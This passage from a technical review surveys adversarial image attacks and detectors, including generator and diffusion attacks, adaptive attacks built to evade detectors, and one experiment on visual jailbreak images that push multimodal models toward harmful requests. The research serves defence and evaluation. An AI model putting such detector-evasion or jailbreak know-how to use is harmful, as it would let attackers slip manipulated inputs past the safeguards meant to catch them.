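The clearest rise in detection with perturbation size comes from another detector that reads only the image. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers per image. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 its gradients, two its edges and texture, and one its distance from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier learns to separate clean from attacked images using these numbers. Its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when training and testing used the same attack, but fell as low as 86.17% when the attacks differed. The lowest accuracy came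 from training on Carlini and Wagner's minimum-size attack and testing on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images.

Yang and colleagues varied the perturbation size in visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a model that takes pictures and text comply with harmful requests. For each size, they paired 500 clean images with 500 attacked ones.

| L∞ limit on the jailbreak image | Detection accuracy | AUROC |
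|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.82% | 0.930 |
| 32/255 | 92.41% | 0.958 |
| 64/255 | 94.83% | 0.970 |
| None | 98.20% | 0.987 |

Here the unbounded attack is the easiest to detect, as the Gaussian model predicts for an attacker who doesn't adjust the pattern. The attack optimised only for the jailbreak, with no penalty for disturbing the 51 features. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so these figures do not show how many clean images the detector would reject in use.

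Yang and colleagues offer a proof that perturbations make clean and attacked images separable, but the proof doesn't extend the result to other attackers. Their first theorem states that the squared distance between the two sets of features is at least the sum of the squared changes in two of them. This is true of any two lists of numbers, and both changes can be zero. Their second theorem assumes that the distance is large. It then constructs a dividing line from the features of both an image and its attacked version, but a defender receives only one of the two.

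*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector based on a network's training history. The method saves a copy of the classifier after each pass through the training data, 104 copies in the main experiment. When an input arrives, every copy makes a prediction, and the detector measures how far each one is from the final model's prediction. This gives a sequence of losses that shows how the network came to its present answer. The detector compresses the sequence, converts it into frequencies and flags the input if the result falls outside the range learned from clean inputs. Against the basic iterative method at 8/255, with a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 97.94% of attacks, but only 9.32% without the compression and frequency steps.

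Gao and colleagues tested three attacks at L∞ sizes of 8/255 and 16/255, on two networks and two image sets, CIFAR-10 and the higher-resolution STL-10. The table gives the detection rate at the smaller size and then the larger, with the false-positive rate set to 1%.

| Attack | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.31% → 99.75% | 99.01% → 99.35% | 98.16% → 99.23% |
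| Basic iterative method | 97.94% → 97.95% | 98.61% → 98.43% | 97.88% → 97.21% |
| PGD | 97.45% → 96.44% | 98.79% → 98.28% | 97.46% → 96.26% |

Doubling the budget made FGSM easier to detect in all three settings and PGD harder to detect. The changes were small, about a percentage point, but on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 the share of PGD attacks missed rose from 2.55% to 3.56%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. FGSM has to use its whole budget in one direction, whereas PGD can use a larger budget to push the image further into the wrong class. Copies of the model saved late in training may then agree with the final model, as they do for clean images. Gao and colleagues do not test this explanation and say only that iterative attacks are stealthier.

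*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies attacks on activations instead of pixels. In collaborative inference, a small device such as a camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. The attacker intercepts the activations and blends them with others that lead to a different label. No pixel changes, so the nearest equivalent of perturbation size is the attack strength, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the blend departs from the original. The attacker knows nothing about the detector. The detector learns to compress and reconstruct unaltered activations, then flags those that it reconstructs badly or that have an unusual compressed form, while allowing for noise on the connection.

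Attacks that produced higher confidence in the wrong label were generally harder to detect. In the VGG19 network, at strength 0.2, the average confidence was 42% when the attacker intercepted layer 12, 71% at layer 18 and 83% at layer 20. At strength 0.8, with noise that Yousefi and Debroy call severe, the detector's AUROC was 0.994 at layer 18 but 0.555 at layer 20, little better than chance. The same noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. They attribute the result to deeper layers letting the attacker produce activations that look more like genuine ones, which raises confidence in the wrong label and makes the attack harder to detect. The result is consistent with the high-margin attacks on feature squeezing, but it is weaker evidence because moving to another layer changes the activations and the detector as well as the confidence. In MobileNet, under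 the same noise, the pattern reversed. The detector did best at layer 40, with an AUROC of 0.981, although the attack produced its highest confidence there.

Varying the strength within a single layer removes that problem. At layer 20 of VGG19, the AUROC under severe noise was 0.820 at strength 0.2, 0.853 at 0.6, 0.555 at 0.8 and 0.657 at 1.0. These figures do not rise with strength, although Yousefi and Debroy write that stronger manipulation is easier to distinguish from noise. Under moderate noise, the AUROC stayed between 0.815 and 0.857.

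*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) records much more of what happens inside the network but does not test how the results depend on perturbation size. It turns each prediction into a graph whose nodes are the parts of the network that the input activated above a threshold. The edges show how values passed from one layer to the next, with weights taken from the network. A second network learns to tell graphs of clean inputs from graphs of attacked ones. When trained and tested on the same attack on CIFAR-10, it classified 96.75% to 99% of inputs correctly across six attacks, three of which used the classifier's gradients. With 1% of clean images rejected, it caught between 89% and 99% of attacks. FGSM and PGD were about equally detectable, at 91% and 90.5%.

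All six attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the customary 8/255. Ben Hmida and Khan chose it to test whether the graphs remain distinguishable under heavy manipulation. Heavy manipulation may be easier for this detector to catch, but there are no results at smaller budgets to compare. A detector trained only on attacks that used gradients was also right 98.33% of the time on attacks that didn't. Judging by the percentages, though, that test probably used only about 60 graphs, so a single error would lower accuracy by 1.7 points. Ben Hmida and Khan found that building each image's graph took 16 to 21 seconds, so they recommend the method more for auditing after the fact than for screening inputs as they arrive.

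### Attackers who know about the detector

FeatureLens and NeuroTrace report results only for oblivious attackers, and Ben Hmida and Khan name adaptive attacks as the next step.

Gao and colleagues did try an adaptive attack. They gave the attacker every saved copy of the classifier and added a penalty for any difference between the attacked image's sequence of losses and the original image's. When they required the two sequences to be very close, the attack fooled the classifier on only 3.3% of images, and the detector caught 95.2% of those. About 0.16% of images therefore fooled the classifier and escaped detection. With a looser requirement, the attack fooled the classifier on 76% of images, but they do not say how many of those the detector caught.

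This test is weak for two reasons. The attack was built on FGSM, which takes a single step and is poorly suited to satisfying two aims at once. It also tried to match the sequence of the original image, when evading the detector only requires a sequence that looks like that of some clean image. An iterative attack aimed directly at the detector's score would have more solutions to choose from, and a larger perturbation budget would add more.

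Pooling evidence from several inputs makes evasion harder. In the Gaussian model, if ten independent inputs each carry the same known pattern with d = 1, combining their scores raises d to √10, or about 3.2, and the detection rate from 26% to 94%. USAD, a method by Zhou and colleagues for testing batches, also pools evidence, but it measures different properties. It compares the activations of incoming images in the classifier's next-to-last layer with those of a clean reference set. One statistic measures how widely each set's activations are spread, and the other compares how the activations respond when small random noise is added to every image. To set the threshold, the test repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and records how large the combined statistic becomes by chance.

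The combined test is close to perfect against standard attacks at 4/255. Zhou and colleagues also used PGD at the same budget on CIFAR-10 to attack the classifier and each statistic together. The table shows the share of fully attacked batches that each test caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Test | Ten images, ordinary PGD | Ten images, adaptive | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of activations | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
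| Response to random noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The spread statistic detected an ordinary attack perfectly but was nearly useless against one designed to evade it. Both attacks had the same budget and differed only in how they arranged the perturbation. The response to noise was less sensitive to the ordinary attack but harder to suppress, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attack cannot easily remove this instability under noise and still fool the classifier. The adaptive comparison uses a single budget, so it does not show how much evasion a larger one would allow.

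The attacker can also keep the same perturbation but mix attacked images with clean ones. When only ten of the 50 images in a batch were attacked, with ordinary PGD at 4/255, the combined test raised an alarm 35% of the time, and the spread statistic alone did so 77.8% of the time. An alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify the attacked images. It may also occur without an attack, since the test responds to any change in the incoming images that affects the same properties.

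## Perturbations made by generator networks (AdvGAN and GAP)

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, usually from the classifier's gradients. With a generator, the attacker instead trains a neural network once against the target classifier. The network can then perturb any image in a single pass, without further access to the classifier. These perturbations can still be limited in size. A paper that introduced one of these attacks suggests that they are easier to detect without a limit.

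### The origin of the claim

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained an early generator of this kind, called an ATN. Its training minimises the sum of two terms. One is the L2 distance between the original image and the output, multiplied by a weight β. The other measures how far the classifier's response is from the one the attacker wants, in which the chosen wrong label comes first and the other labels keep their order. The generator's last layer keeps every value within the valid range for a pixel. Nothing else limits the perturbation, so a black pixel may become white if that lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

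On MNIST, lowering β made the attack stronger and the digits less similar to the originals. With one generator design, the success rate rose from 69.1% at β = 0.010 to 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001.

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2018) present GAP, a rival method to the ATN, and compare the two in their review of earlier work. They remark that the ATN has no fixed bound on the size of its perturbations, "which might make perturbations detectable at inference time". They word this as a conjecture, cite no evidence for it, and test no detector on either the ATN or their own attack.

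It is a reasonable guess about an attacker who ignores the detector, but even then, whether it holds depends on the kind of change. Baluja and Fischer observed that their generators did not change the large empty regions of a digit, added no scattered noise, and mostly darkened patches of the lighter strokes. Corbino's gradient-energy detector would probably respond less to such patches than to scattered noise of the same L2 size.

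### AdvGAN's soft bound

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which adds a third network to the generator and the classifier. This discriminator, D, sees clean and attacked images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator, G, learns to fool it. Researchers call such a pair a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Given an image x, the generator outputs a perturbation G(x), and the attacker submits x + G(x). Training the generator minimises

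L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge.

The attack term, L_adv, measures how far the attacker's chosen label trails the classifier's preferred one, and it is zero once the chosen label leads. The realism term, L_GAN, falls when the discriminator takes attacked images for real ones. The hinge term penalises size:

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ],

where E is the average over training images and c is a size that the attacker chooses. A perturbation smaller than c costs nothing, and a larger one costs β for each unit above c.

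This bound is soft. For example, let c = 1.5 and β = 1, and ignore the realism term. Suppose that on one image a perturbation of size 1.5 leaves the chosen label 0.8 behind, while one of size 2.0 puts it ahead. The larger perturbation lowers the attack term by 0.8 and raises the penalty by 0.5, so the total loss falls by 0.3 and training favours the perturbation that exceeds c. A higher β would make this rarer, but the penalty applies only during training, and nothing in the loss stops the finished generator from exceeding c on a new image. Wiyatno and colleagues' description of the hinge term as keeping perturbations bounded in magnitude is therefore only loosely true.

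AdvGAN's published results nevertheless come from bounded attacks, because Xiao and colleagues limited every attack to an L∞ norm of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 for a fair comparison. The loss contains no L∞ term, so a separate step, most likely clipping, must have enforced these limits. Whatever the value of c, they also limit the L2 norm to at most 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 for an MNIST digit and 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image.

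Within the limit of 0.3, Xiao and colleagues measured what each part of the loss contributes:

| Loss used to train the generator (MNIST, L∞ limit 0.3) | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Attack term and a plain L2 penalty | 86.2% |
| Attack term and hinge penalty | 91.1% |
| Attack term, hinge penalty and discriminator | 98.3% |

The plain penalty, like the ATN's, increases with the size of the perturbation, so it trains the generator to make perturbations smaller even when they are already within the limit, whereas the hinge penalty is zero below c. That would explain the first gain, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

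The gain from the discriminator is harder to explain, because requiring realism as well could not have improved a generator that was already as effective as the limit allowed. Generators trained with the simpler losses must therefore have been less effective than that, and the discriminator somehow helped, perhaps by making training more stable or by helping the generator cope with new images. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN succeeds because its images look closer to real ones. Poursaeed and colleagues report that adding a discriminator's loss gave worse results when they trained a generator to produce one pattern for all images.

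AdvGAN's tests against defences do not show how detectable it is, because the defences were classifiers retrained to classify attacked images correctly, and none could reject an image. The attacker did not know about the defences. AdvGAN fooled them on 5.6% to 18.7% of MNIST images and 13.9% to 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images, more often than two gradient-based attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### GAP's hard bound

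GAP enforces its limit on every output. It measures the norm of the generator's output and multiplies the whole perturbation by

min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖).

With ε = 2,000, measured in L2 on pixel values from 0 to 255, an output of size 5,000 shrinks to 40% of that and one of 1,500 stays as it is. The formula only caps the perturbation's norm, because it never enlarges a small output, although Poursaeed and colleagues say it fixes the norm. They then clip the attacked image to the valid pixel range, which can only reduce the perturbation's size further.

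Clipping a perturbation to meet a size limit can alter its pattern, while rescaling only makes the pattern fainter. Suppose a perturbation changes one pixel by 0.02 and another by 0.10, and the L∞ limit is 0.05. Clipping reduces only the larger change, giving 0.02 and 0.05. Rescaling halves both, giving 0.01 and 0.05. Because GAP rescales its perturbations, a detector that looks for a characteristic pattern would find the same one at any limit, provided the generator did not change.

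Each limit requires training a new generator, which learns a perturbation suited to that limit. Under an L2 limit, GAP learned a single pattern with a bird-like shape in one corner. Under an L∞ limit, it spread the change over the picture to use the full allowance at each pixel.

An attacker succeeds less often under a tighter limit on perturbation size. The table shows how often GAP changed the predictions of three ImageNet classifiers when it made a separate perturbation for each image.

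| Classifier | L∞ limit 7/255 | 10/255 | 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Against VGG16, reducing the limit from 13 to 7 lowered the fooling rate by almost 22 percentage points. If the conjecture about detection is right, the smaller perturbations are also harder to detect. Whether that makes up for the lower fooling rate depends on how many more of them a detector would miss, which nobody measured in this experiment.

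### Which generators limit size

Two later variants of AdvGAN combine penalties with explicit limits. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, changed how the generator learns from the classifier so that its images would fool other classifiers too. They kept the hinge and the discriminator, and their definition of an attack includes a maximum size ε. (They also credit AdvGAN with 92.76% attack success in a public MNIST challenge. That figure is the share of attacked digits the robust classifier still labelled correctly, so the attack succeeded on about 7%.)

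*PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the generator several times, adding a little more perturbation at each step. It penalises the L2 size of every step and the L2 distance from the original image, and also clips the result.

| Method | Penalty during training | Hard limit on the output |
|---|---|---|
| ATN | L2 distance from the original | Valid pixel range only |
| AdvGAN, as defined | L2 size above c | None |
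| AdvGAN, as Xiao and colleagues tested it | L2 size above c | L∞ of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |
| GAP | None | Rescaling to at most ε, in L2 or L∞ |
| GE-AdvGAN | L2 size above c | Maximum size ε in the definition of the attack |
| PAR-AdvGAN | L2 size of each step and of the total | Clipping, with ε at 16/255 or 20/255 |

All of these methods constrain the size of the perturbation to some degree, although attacks that synthesise a whole image with a generative model can leave it unconstrained. "Generator-based" therefore describes how an attacker makes a perturbation, not its size.

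Zhang and colleagues argue in their main text that AdvGAN fails to constrain the distance from the original image and that its perturbations escalate, but in their appendix they credit its hinge loss with limiting the perturbations effectively. Both claims can be true, because the first can apply to repeated passes through the generator and the second to a single pass. In a single pass, G(x) is the whole change to the image, and the hinge loss penalises its size above a threshold c. If an attacker feeds the output back into the generator, the hinge loss applies to each step but not to their sum. With c = 1.5, three steps of size 1.5 in the same direction incur no penalty, yet they move the image by 4.5.

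Their experiments also show why giving attacks equal limits does not make a fair comparison. They report a measured size, called the perturbation rate, alongside each limit. The single-step FGSM attack had a rate of 8.79 at a limit of 9, so the rate is evidently an average change per pixel value, out of 255. PGD needed a limit of 16 to reach 8.76, while AdvGAN reached 8.41 at a limit of only 10. At the same limit, AdvGAN's average change could be considerably larger than PGD's, and a difference in detection might reflect only that difference in size.

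Zhang and colleagues instead compared attacks at similar measured sizes. They made adversarial images against Inception-v3 and tested them on seven other classifiers. At measured sizes between 8.3 and 8.8, PAR-AdvGAN fooled these classifiers 55.6% of the time on average, AdvGAN 31.0%, PGD 25.3% and FGSM 18.9%. This is also the right design for comparing detectability, but they included no detector. Some of the measured sizes also look unreliable. For one of the other source networks, the paper lists the same three sizes for AdvGAN and FGSM, to four decimal places, although the two attacks had very different size limits.

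A generator may also fail to benefit from a larger size limit. When Zhang and colleagues trained AdvGAN against ResNet-50, its average success rate was 22.8% at a measured perturbation size of 8.3, 27.7% at 9.2 and 17.3% at 10.4. Unlike the best attacker, a generator trained for one limit cannot go back to smaller perturbations, so if it succeeds undetected less often at a larger size, the cause could be either poor training or good detection.

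### Size or pattern?

Two comparisons would test the conjecture: one attack at several sizes, and several attacks at one size.

There is evidence of the first kind for PGD, a gradient-based attack. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, reports how often eight detectors caught PGD at L∞ limits of 8/255 and 16/255. Five caught clearly more at the larger limit. The biggest improvement was from 57.06% to 93.24%, with the false-positive rate unchanged at 6.56%. Another detector caught every attack at both limits, and one caught under 1% at both. The eighth fell from 8.2% to 0.2%. Its false-positive rate was 5.07%, so it flagged the larger perturbations far less often than clean images.

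The size of the perturbations used to train a detector also affects what it catches. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (2023) reports that a detector trained on one classifier's adversarial examples did less well on another's when the attack was iterative FGSM with very small perturbations. It suggests that training on small perturbations puts the detector's boundary close to clean images, where larger perturbations also cross it, while training on large ones puts the boundary farther away, so the detector misses small perturbations. If this also holds for generators, a defender should train on the smallest perturbations that still fool the classifier.

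Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* that attacks based on GANs and diffusion models are harder for existing detectors to catch than gradient-based ones. Their explanation is that gradient-based attacks spread noise fairly evenly across the picture, while generators concentrate it in detailed and eye-catching parts and leave the background almost untouched.

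Their own detector relies on this difference. They collect the noise that FGSM produces, fit a Gaussian distribution to it, and vary that distribution randomly between batches of training images. Masks confine the noise to the salient, detailed parts of each image. A network learns to distinguish these imitations from clean images without training on any real generator attacks.

The theory behind the method is less convincing for generators. It models each attack's noise as Gaussian with the same spread in every pixel, truncated at a shared limit ε, and the argument is that all such distributions lie close together. But the detector was built because generator noise is uneven, and an attack with only a soft bound has no ε at which to truncate. The masks are a practical fix for this unevenness, which the theorem does not cover. The summary comparison of five detectors, with AUROCs from 0.87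 to 0.99, also uses a gradient-based attack, so it does not test the claim about generators.

Recurring patterns may make a generator easier to catch. GAP's universal version adds one fixed pattern to every image, and its image-specific version also converged to simple patterns, combined with features of the input. The Gaussian model of a known pattern shows how much repetition could help a defender. Suppose every attacked image contains the same pattern with d = 3, and the defender doesn't know it but has collected n attacked images. Averaging them cancels much of the noise and leaves the pattern. Testing new images of 3,072 values for that average works as well as testing for a known pattern of strength

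d² / √(d² + 3072/n).

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the defender catches about 41% of attacks after collecting 100 images and 83% after 1,000, compared with 91% for a defender who knows the pattern exactly. If an attack of the same size used a pattern that changed unpredictably from image to image, averaging would not reveal it, and this test would flag it no more often than clean inputs. The percentages are only illustrative because photographs are much harder to analyze than Gaussian noise, but repeating a pattern can make an attack much easier to detect even when its size stays the same.

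Separating these effects would require running generator and gradient-based attacks against the same detectors at the same measured size, not just under the same size limit. A limited search found no such experiment. The closest evidence comes from human viewers, with the attacks matched on success instead of size. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), people picked out PGD images with enlarged perturbations 92.9% of the time and images from a generative model 76.8% of the time. The conjecture that unbounded generator perturbations are easier to detect therefore remains untested, as does the claim that generator perturbations are harder to detect at equal size.

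### Does the discriminator hide the attack?

AdvGAN trains its generator to fool a network that separates attacked images from clean ones, as a detector does. Its outputs might therefore be hard for other detectors to catch.

In theory, a GAN is fully trained when its discriminator can do no better than chance, because generated and real images then follow the same distribution. A successful attack cannot reach that point. The MNIST classifiers that Xiao and colleagues used mislabel about 1% of clean digits, while AdvGAN's success rate was 98.3%. If attacked digits keep their true labels, a detector that flags every mislabeled input would catch 98.3% of attacks with a false-positive rate of about 1%. That would be impossible if attacked and clean images followed the same distribution. This detector is impractical because it requires the true labels, but it shows that AdvGAN's generator can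 only fool a discriminator that is far from ideal. A different detector may detect attacks that the discriminator missed.

How well a perturbation trained to fool the discriminator evades another detector should depend on what that detector measures. The discriminator receives only images, so it trains the generator to imitate the statistics of ordinary images. This could help against detectors that also use only the image, such as Corbino's or FeatureLens, but it does not train the generator to make the classifier's predictions or activations look normal. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that the discriminator controls the authenticity of a perturbation but does not assess its effect on the classifier.

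Feature squeezing, which relies on the classifier's predictions, may still work against AdvGAN. Xiao and colleagues set the required margin κ to zero, so training did not reward the generator for pushing an image further once the chosen label was ahead. Squeezing did best against attacks with small margins, before Sharma and Chen raised κ. But a generator cannot adjust each image as precisely as a separate optimisation can, so some of its outputs will land well past the boundary, though no one appears to have measured how many.

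A discriminator may also leave traces that another detector could use. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that real and generated images differ markedly at high frequencies, and that generator-based attacks can produce abnormal colours at those frequencies. Human judgement is a poor guide to such traces. In Xiao and colleagues' study, people chose the AdvGAN image as the more realistic of a pair 49.4% of the time, close to chance, but the perturbation had an L∞ limit of 0.01, less than three levels out of 255. Viewers may fail to see a change that small whether or not a discriminator shaped it.

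The defender also has an advantage in timing. AdvGAN's discriminator trains alongside the generator, so the outputs it has to recognise keep changing. A detector can train on the outputs of a finished generator, which are the fixed population that Gilmer and colleagues describe. The advantage lasts until the attacker trains a new generator with the defender's detector in place of the discriminator.

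## Adversarial images synthesised without any bound

AdvGAN and GAP alter an existing image, so their perturbations have a size even when no bound is set. An attacker can instead use a generative model to produce the entire image.

### Searching a generator for misclassified images

Song, Shu and colleagues developed this attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They used a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a label, such as "3", and a list of random numbers called the latent code. The label determines which digit appears, and the code determines everything else, such as the digit's slant and thickness. Changing the code while keeping the label should give another picture of a 3. The attack searches for a code whose picture the target classifier misclassifies.

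The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second falls as a separate classifier, trained along with the GAN, becomes more confident in the right label, which discourages drift towards a different digit. The third penalises any number in the code that moves more than a set distance from its random starting value. This soft bound applies to the code, not the pixels, and is meant to produce varied images, since the search might otherwise end at the same picture every time.

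With no original image, there is no perturbation to measure. The image generated from the search's starting code could stand in for the original, but many starting codes could lead to the same final image, each giving a different "size". The distance to the nearest training image is not a good substitute either. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured it for ten generated digits they had picked for their resemblance to the training set. The nearest training digits were 3.28 away in L2 and 0.838 in L∞, compared with about 1.5 and 0.1 for typical perturbations. These distances show that the generator was not copying training digits, but they don't measure how much an attacker changed, because a genuine new handwritten digit also lies some way from every training digit.

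An image synthesised from scratch has no original whose label it can be assumed to share, so people have to supply the true label. Song and colleagues had five online workers label each image, with the option of saying it showed no digit, and took the majority vote. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with proven limits on how often L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 could succeed. For the stronger classifier, by Kolter and Wong, the limit was 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each digit that this classifier misclassified, and people gave the intended label to 88.8% of them. For the other classifier, the proven limit was 35.0%, and people gave the intended label to 86.6% of the generated images. The rate was lowest for images meant as ones, at 57.3% for Kolter and Wong's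 classifier and 48.3% for the other. Every image in the test had already fooled the classifier, so these percentages measure how many of the images still looked like the intended digit to people, not how often a search for such images succeeds.

### Training the generator to attack

Dunn and colleagues took a trained GAN and continued its training with an added reward for fooling one particular classifier, so the generator could produce adversarial images without a separate search for each one. When the target was Wong and Kolter's provably robust MNIST classifier, people gave the intended label to 80% of the misclassified images, compared with 66% when the GAN had no extra training.

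When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN from scratch to make images both realistic and misleading, the gradients for the two goals came to point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that made the images more misleading tended to make them less realistic. Starting from an already trained GAN reduced this conflict but did not remove it. On ImageNet, retraining a generator so that its images received a chosen wrong label typically lowered its Inception Score, an automatic measure of how recognisable and varied the images are, from 70 to 12. An attack with no pixel limit may therefore still make images less realistic in a way that a detector could use.

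They also tested retraining as a defence. In each round they added 80,000 attack images to the classifier's training data and trained it until it labelled nearly all of them correctly. They then retrained the generator against the new classifier, and it again fooled the classifier more than 80% of the time, even after 30 rounds. A detector trained on one generator's outputs could face the same problem, though they did not test one.

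### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains, with a label or text prompt guiding the content. The newer attacks also push the image slightly, as it forms, in the direction that makes the target classifier more confident in a wrong label.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, describe the goal as sampling images that belong to class y but that the classifier f assigns to another class, a. By Bayes' rule, such images have the density

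q(x) ∝ p(x | y) · p_f(a | x),

where p(x | y) is the density of natural images of class y, and p_f(a | x) is the probability that f gives to the wrong label. The diffusion model supplies p(x | y), and the classifier's gradient supplies p_f(a | x). AdvDiff also adjusts the starting noise after seeing how the classifier labels the finished image, and then generates again.

On ImageNet, AdvDiff fooled an undefended ResNet-50 classifier 99.8% of the time. It fooled a version trained on attacked images 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack, a standard set of bounded attacks, at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Dai and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower for better images. The diffusion model's FID was 12.3 without the attack and 16.2 with it.

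Across eight defences, the targeted version of AdvDiff succeeded 36.8% of the time on average, compared with 30.7% for AutoAttack, a bounded attack. AutoAttack did better against three of the defences, including the reduction in colour levels that feature squeezing uses. An untargeted version of AdvDiff averaged about 69% but produced lower-quality images.

*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) creates adversarial images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. It adjusts the unfinished image until the classifier is fooled, then stops, resuming if later steps undo the effect. It also averages the adjustments over recent steps to make them steadier. Its images fooled ResNet-50 99.18% of the time and had an FID of 14.49 when measured against Stable Diffusion's unattacked images. AdvDiff, rebuilt on Stable Diffusion for comparison, had an FID of 34.25.

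Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also give reasons to distrust success rates in this field. They report that nearly half the images from two rival methods were invalid. Such images can raise a method's success rate, because a classifier will naturally mislabel a picture that no longer shows the requested object. Even after they had removed ambiguous prompts, ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% of the images generated with no attack. VENOM's success rate against a version of ResNet-50 trained on attacked images was 34.68%. If that figure counts any wrong label, much of it may come from ordinary errors rather than the attack.

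*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses similar guidance but can also blend in the most important parts of a reference photograph. Its images fooled ResNet-50 97.6% of the time, and the same images fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. The images had an FID of 44.9, compared with 72.7 for PGD.

With a reference photograph, there is again an original to compare with, and the changes are modest. Huang and Tang report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.8 decibels, or a typical change of about 7 levels out of 255 in each pixel value. The typical change in their PGD images was about 16 levels. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 7 levels has an L2 size of about 11, slightly less than the 12.2 that comes from shifting every value by 8/255.

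The table shows how each attack did against a classifier built or trained to resist perturbations. The datasets, classifiers and definitions of success differ, so the rates cannot be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | How it makes the image | Classifier attacked | Success | Check on the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Search of a GAN's latent codes | Certified, MNIST | 88.8% | Labels from people |
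| Dunn and colleagues | GAN retrained to attack | Certified, MNIST | 80% | Labels from people |
| AdvDiff | Guided diffusion from a label | Trained on attacked images, ImageNet | 92.4% | Automatic quality scores |
| VENOM | Guided diffusion from text | Trained on attacked images, ImageNet | 34.7% | Automatic scores and inspection |
| ScoreAdv | Guided diffusion, optional photograph | Trained on attacked images, ImageNet | 57.6% | Automatic quality scores |

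These rates measure how often the attacks succeed, not how often they succeed undetected. The defences in the experiments retrain the classifier, clean up the image or add randomness, and the system still classifies the image.

### Why a norm certificate does not help

A norm certificate for a classifier f guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance r of x. If f labels x correctly, and the true label stays the same within that distance, then f is right about all of these inputs. The certificates for the MNIST classifiers cover small regions around known digits. A digit synthesised from scratch normally lies outside all of these regions, so misclassifying it contradicts none of the proofs. Song and colleagues therefore do not claim to have broken the certified defences.

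Randomised smoothing, a certified defence that works on large images, makes this easy to see. It adds different Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half under noise of standard deviation σ, no L2 perturbation smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.64.

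This formula does not use the true label. If an attacker synthesises an image of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" on 90% of the noisy copies, that image also receives a radius of 0.64. The certificate is valid, and it guarantees that the classifier will answer "dog" for every image within 0.64 of this one.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, tested randomised smoothing on images from StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for style and noise. Changing the style variables can alter colours, poses or which objects appear, while changing the noise variables alters only fine detail. They ran 400 style-based and 400 noise-based adversarial images through a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5.

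| Images | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1% |
| Adversarial, noise variables changed | 37.8% |
| Adversarial, style variables changed | 21.7% |

Most of the errors appear to be genuine. In a separate check of 2,400 images of each kind, people's majority label matched the intended one for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. The attack may also not have been as strong as possible. Poursaeed and colleagues stopped changing each image as soon as it fooled the attacked model, which was apparently unsmoothed, and they expect further changes to lower the accuracy more.

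They write that their attack can "break" the certified defence. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, which reports the same figures, more accurately says that the attack gets around the defence by using a different threat model. The L2 distances between the original and adversarial images were large, so the defence's guarantee did not apply to these changes.

### Testing for unnatural images

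Song and colleagues suggest that a reliable test for a shift away from the training data would help against both bounded and unrestricted attacks. How much it could help depends on how good the generator is.

Suppose the attacker samples perfectly from the density q(x) that AdvDiff aims for, while clean inputs have the density p(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible detector flags inputs for which q(x)/p(x) is large. Bayes' rule gives

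q(x) / p(x) ∝ p(y | x) · p_f(a | x),

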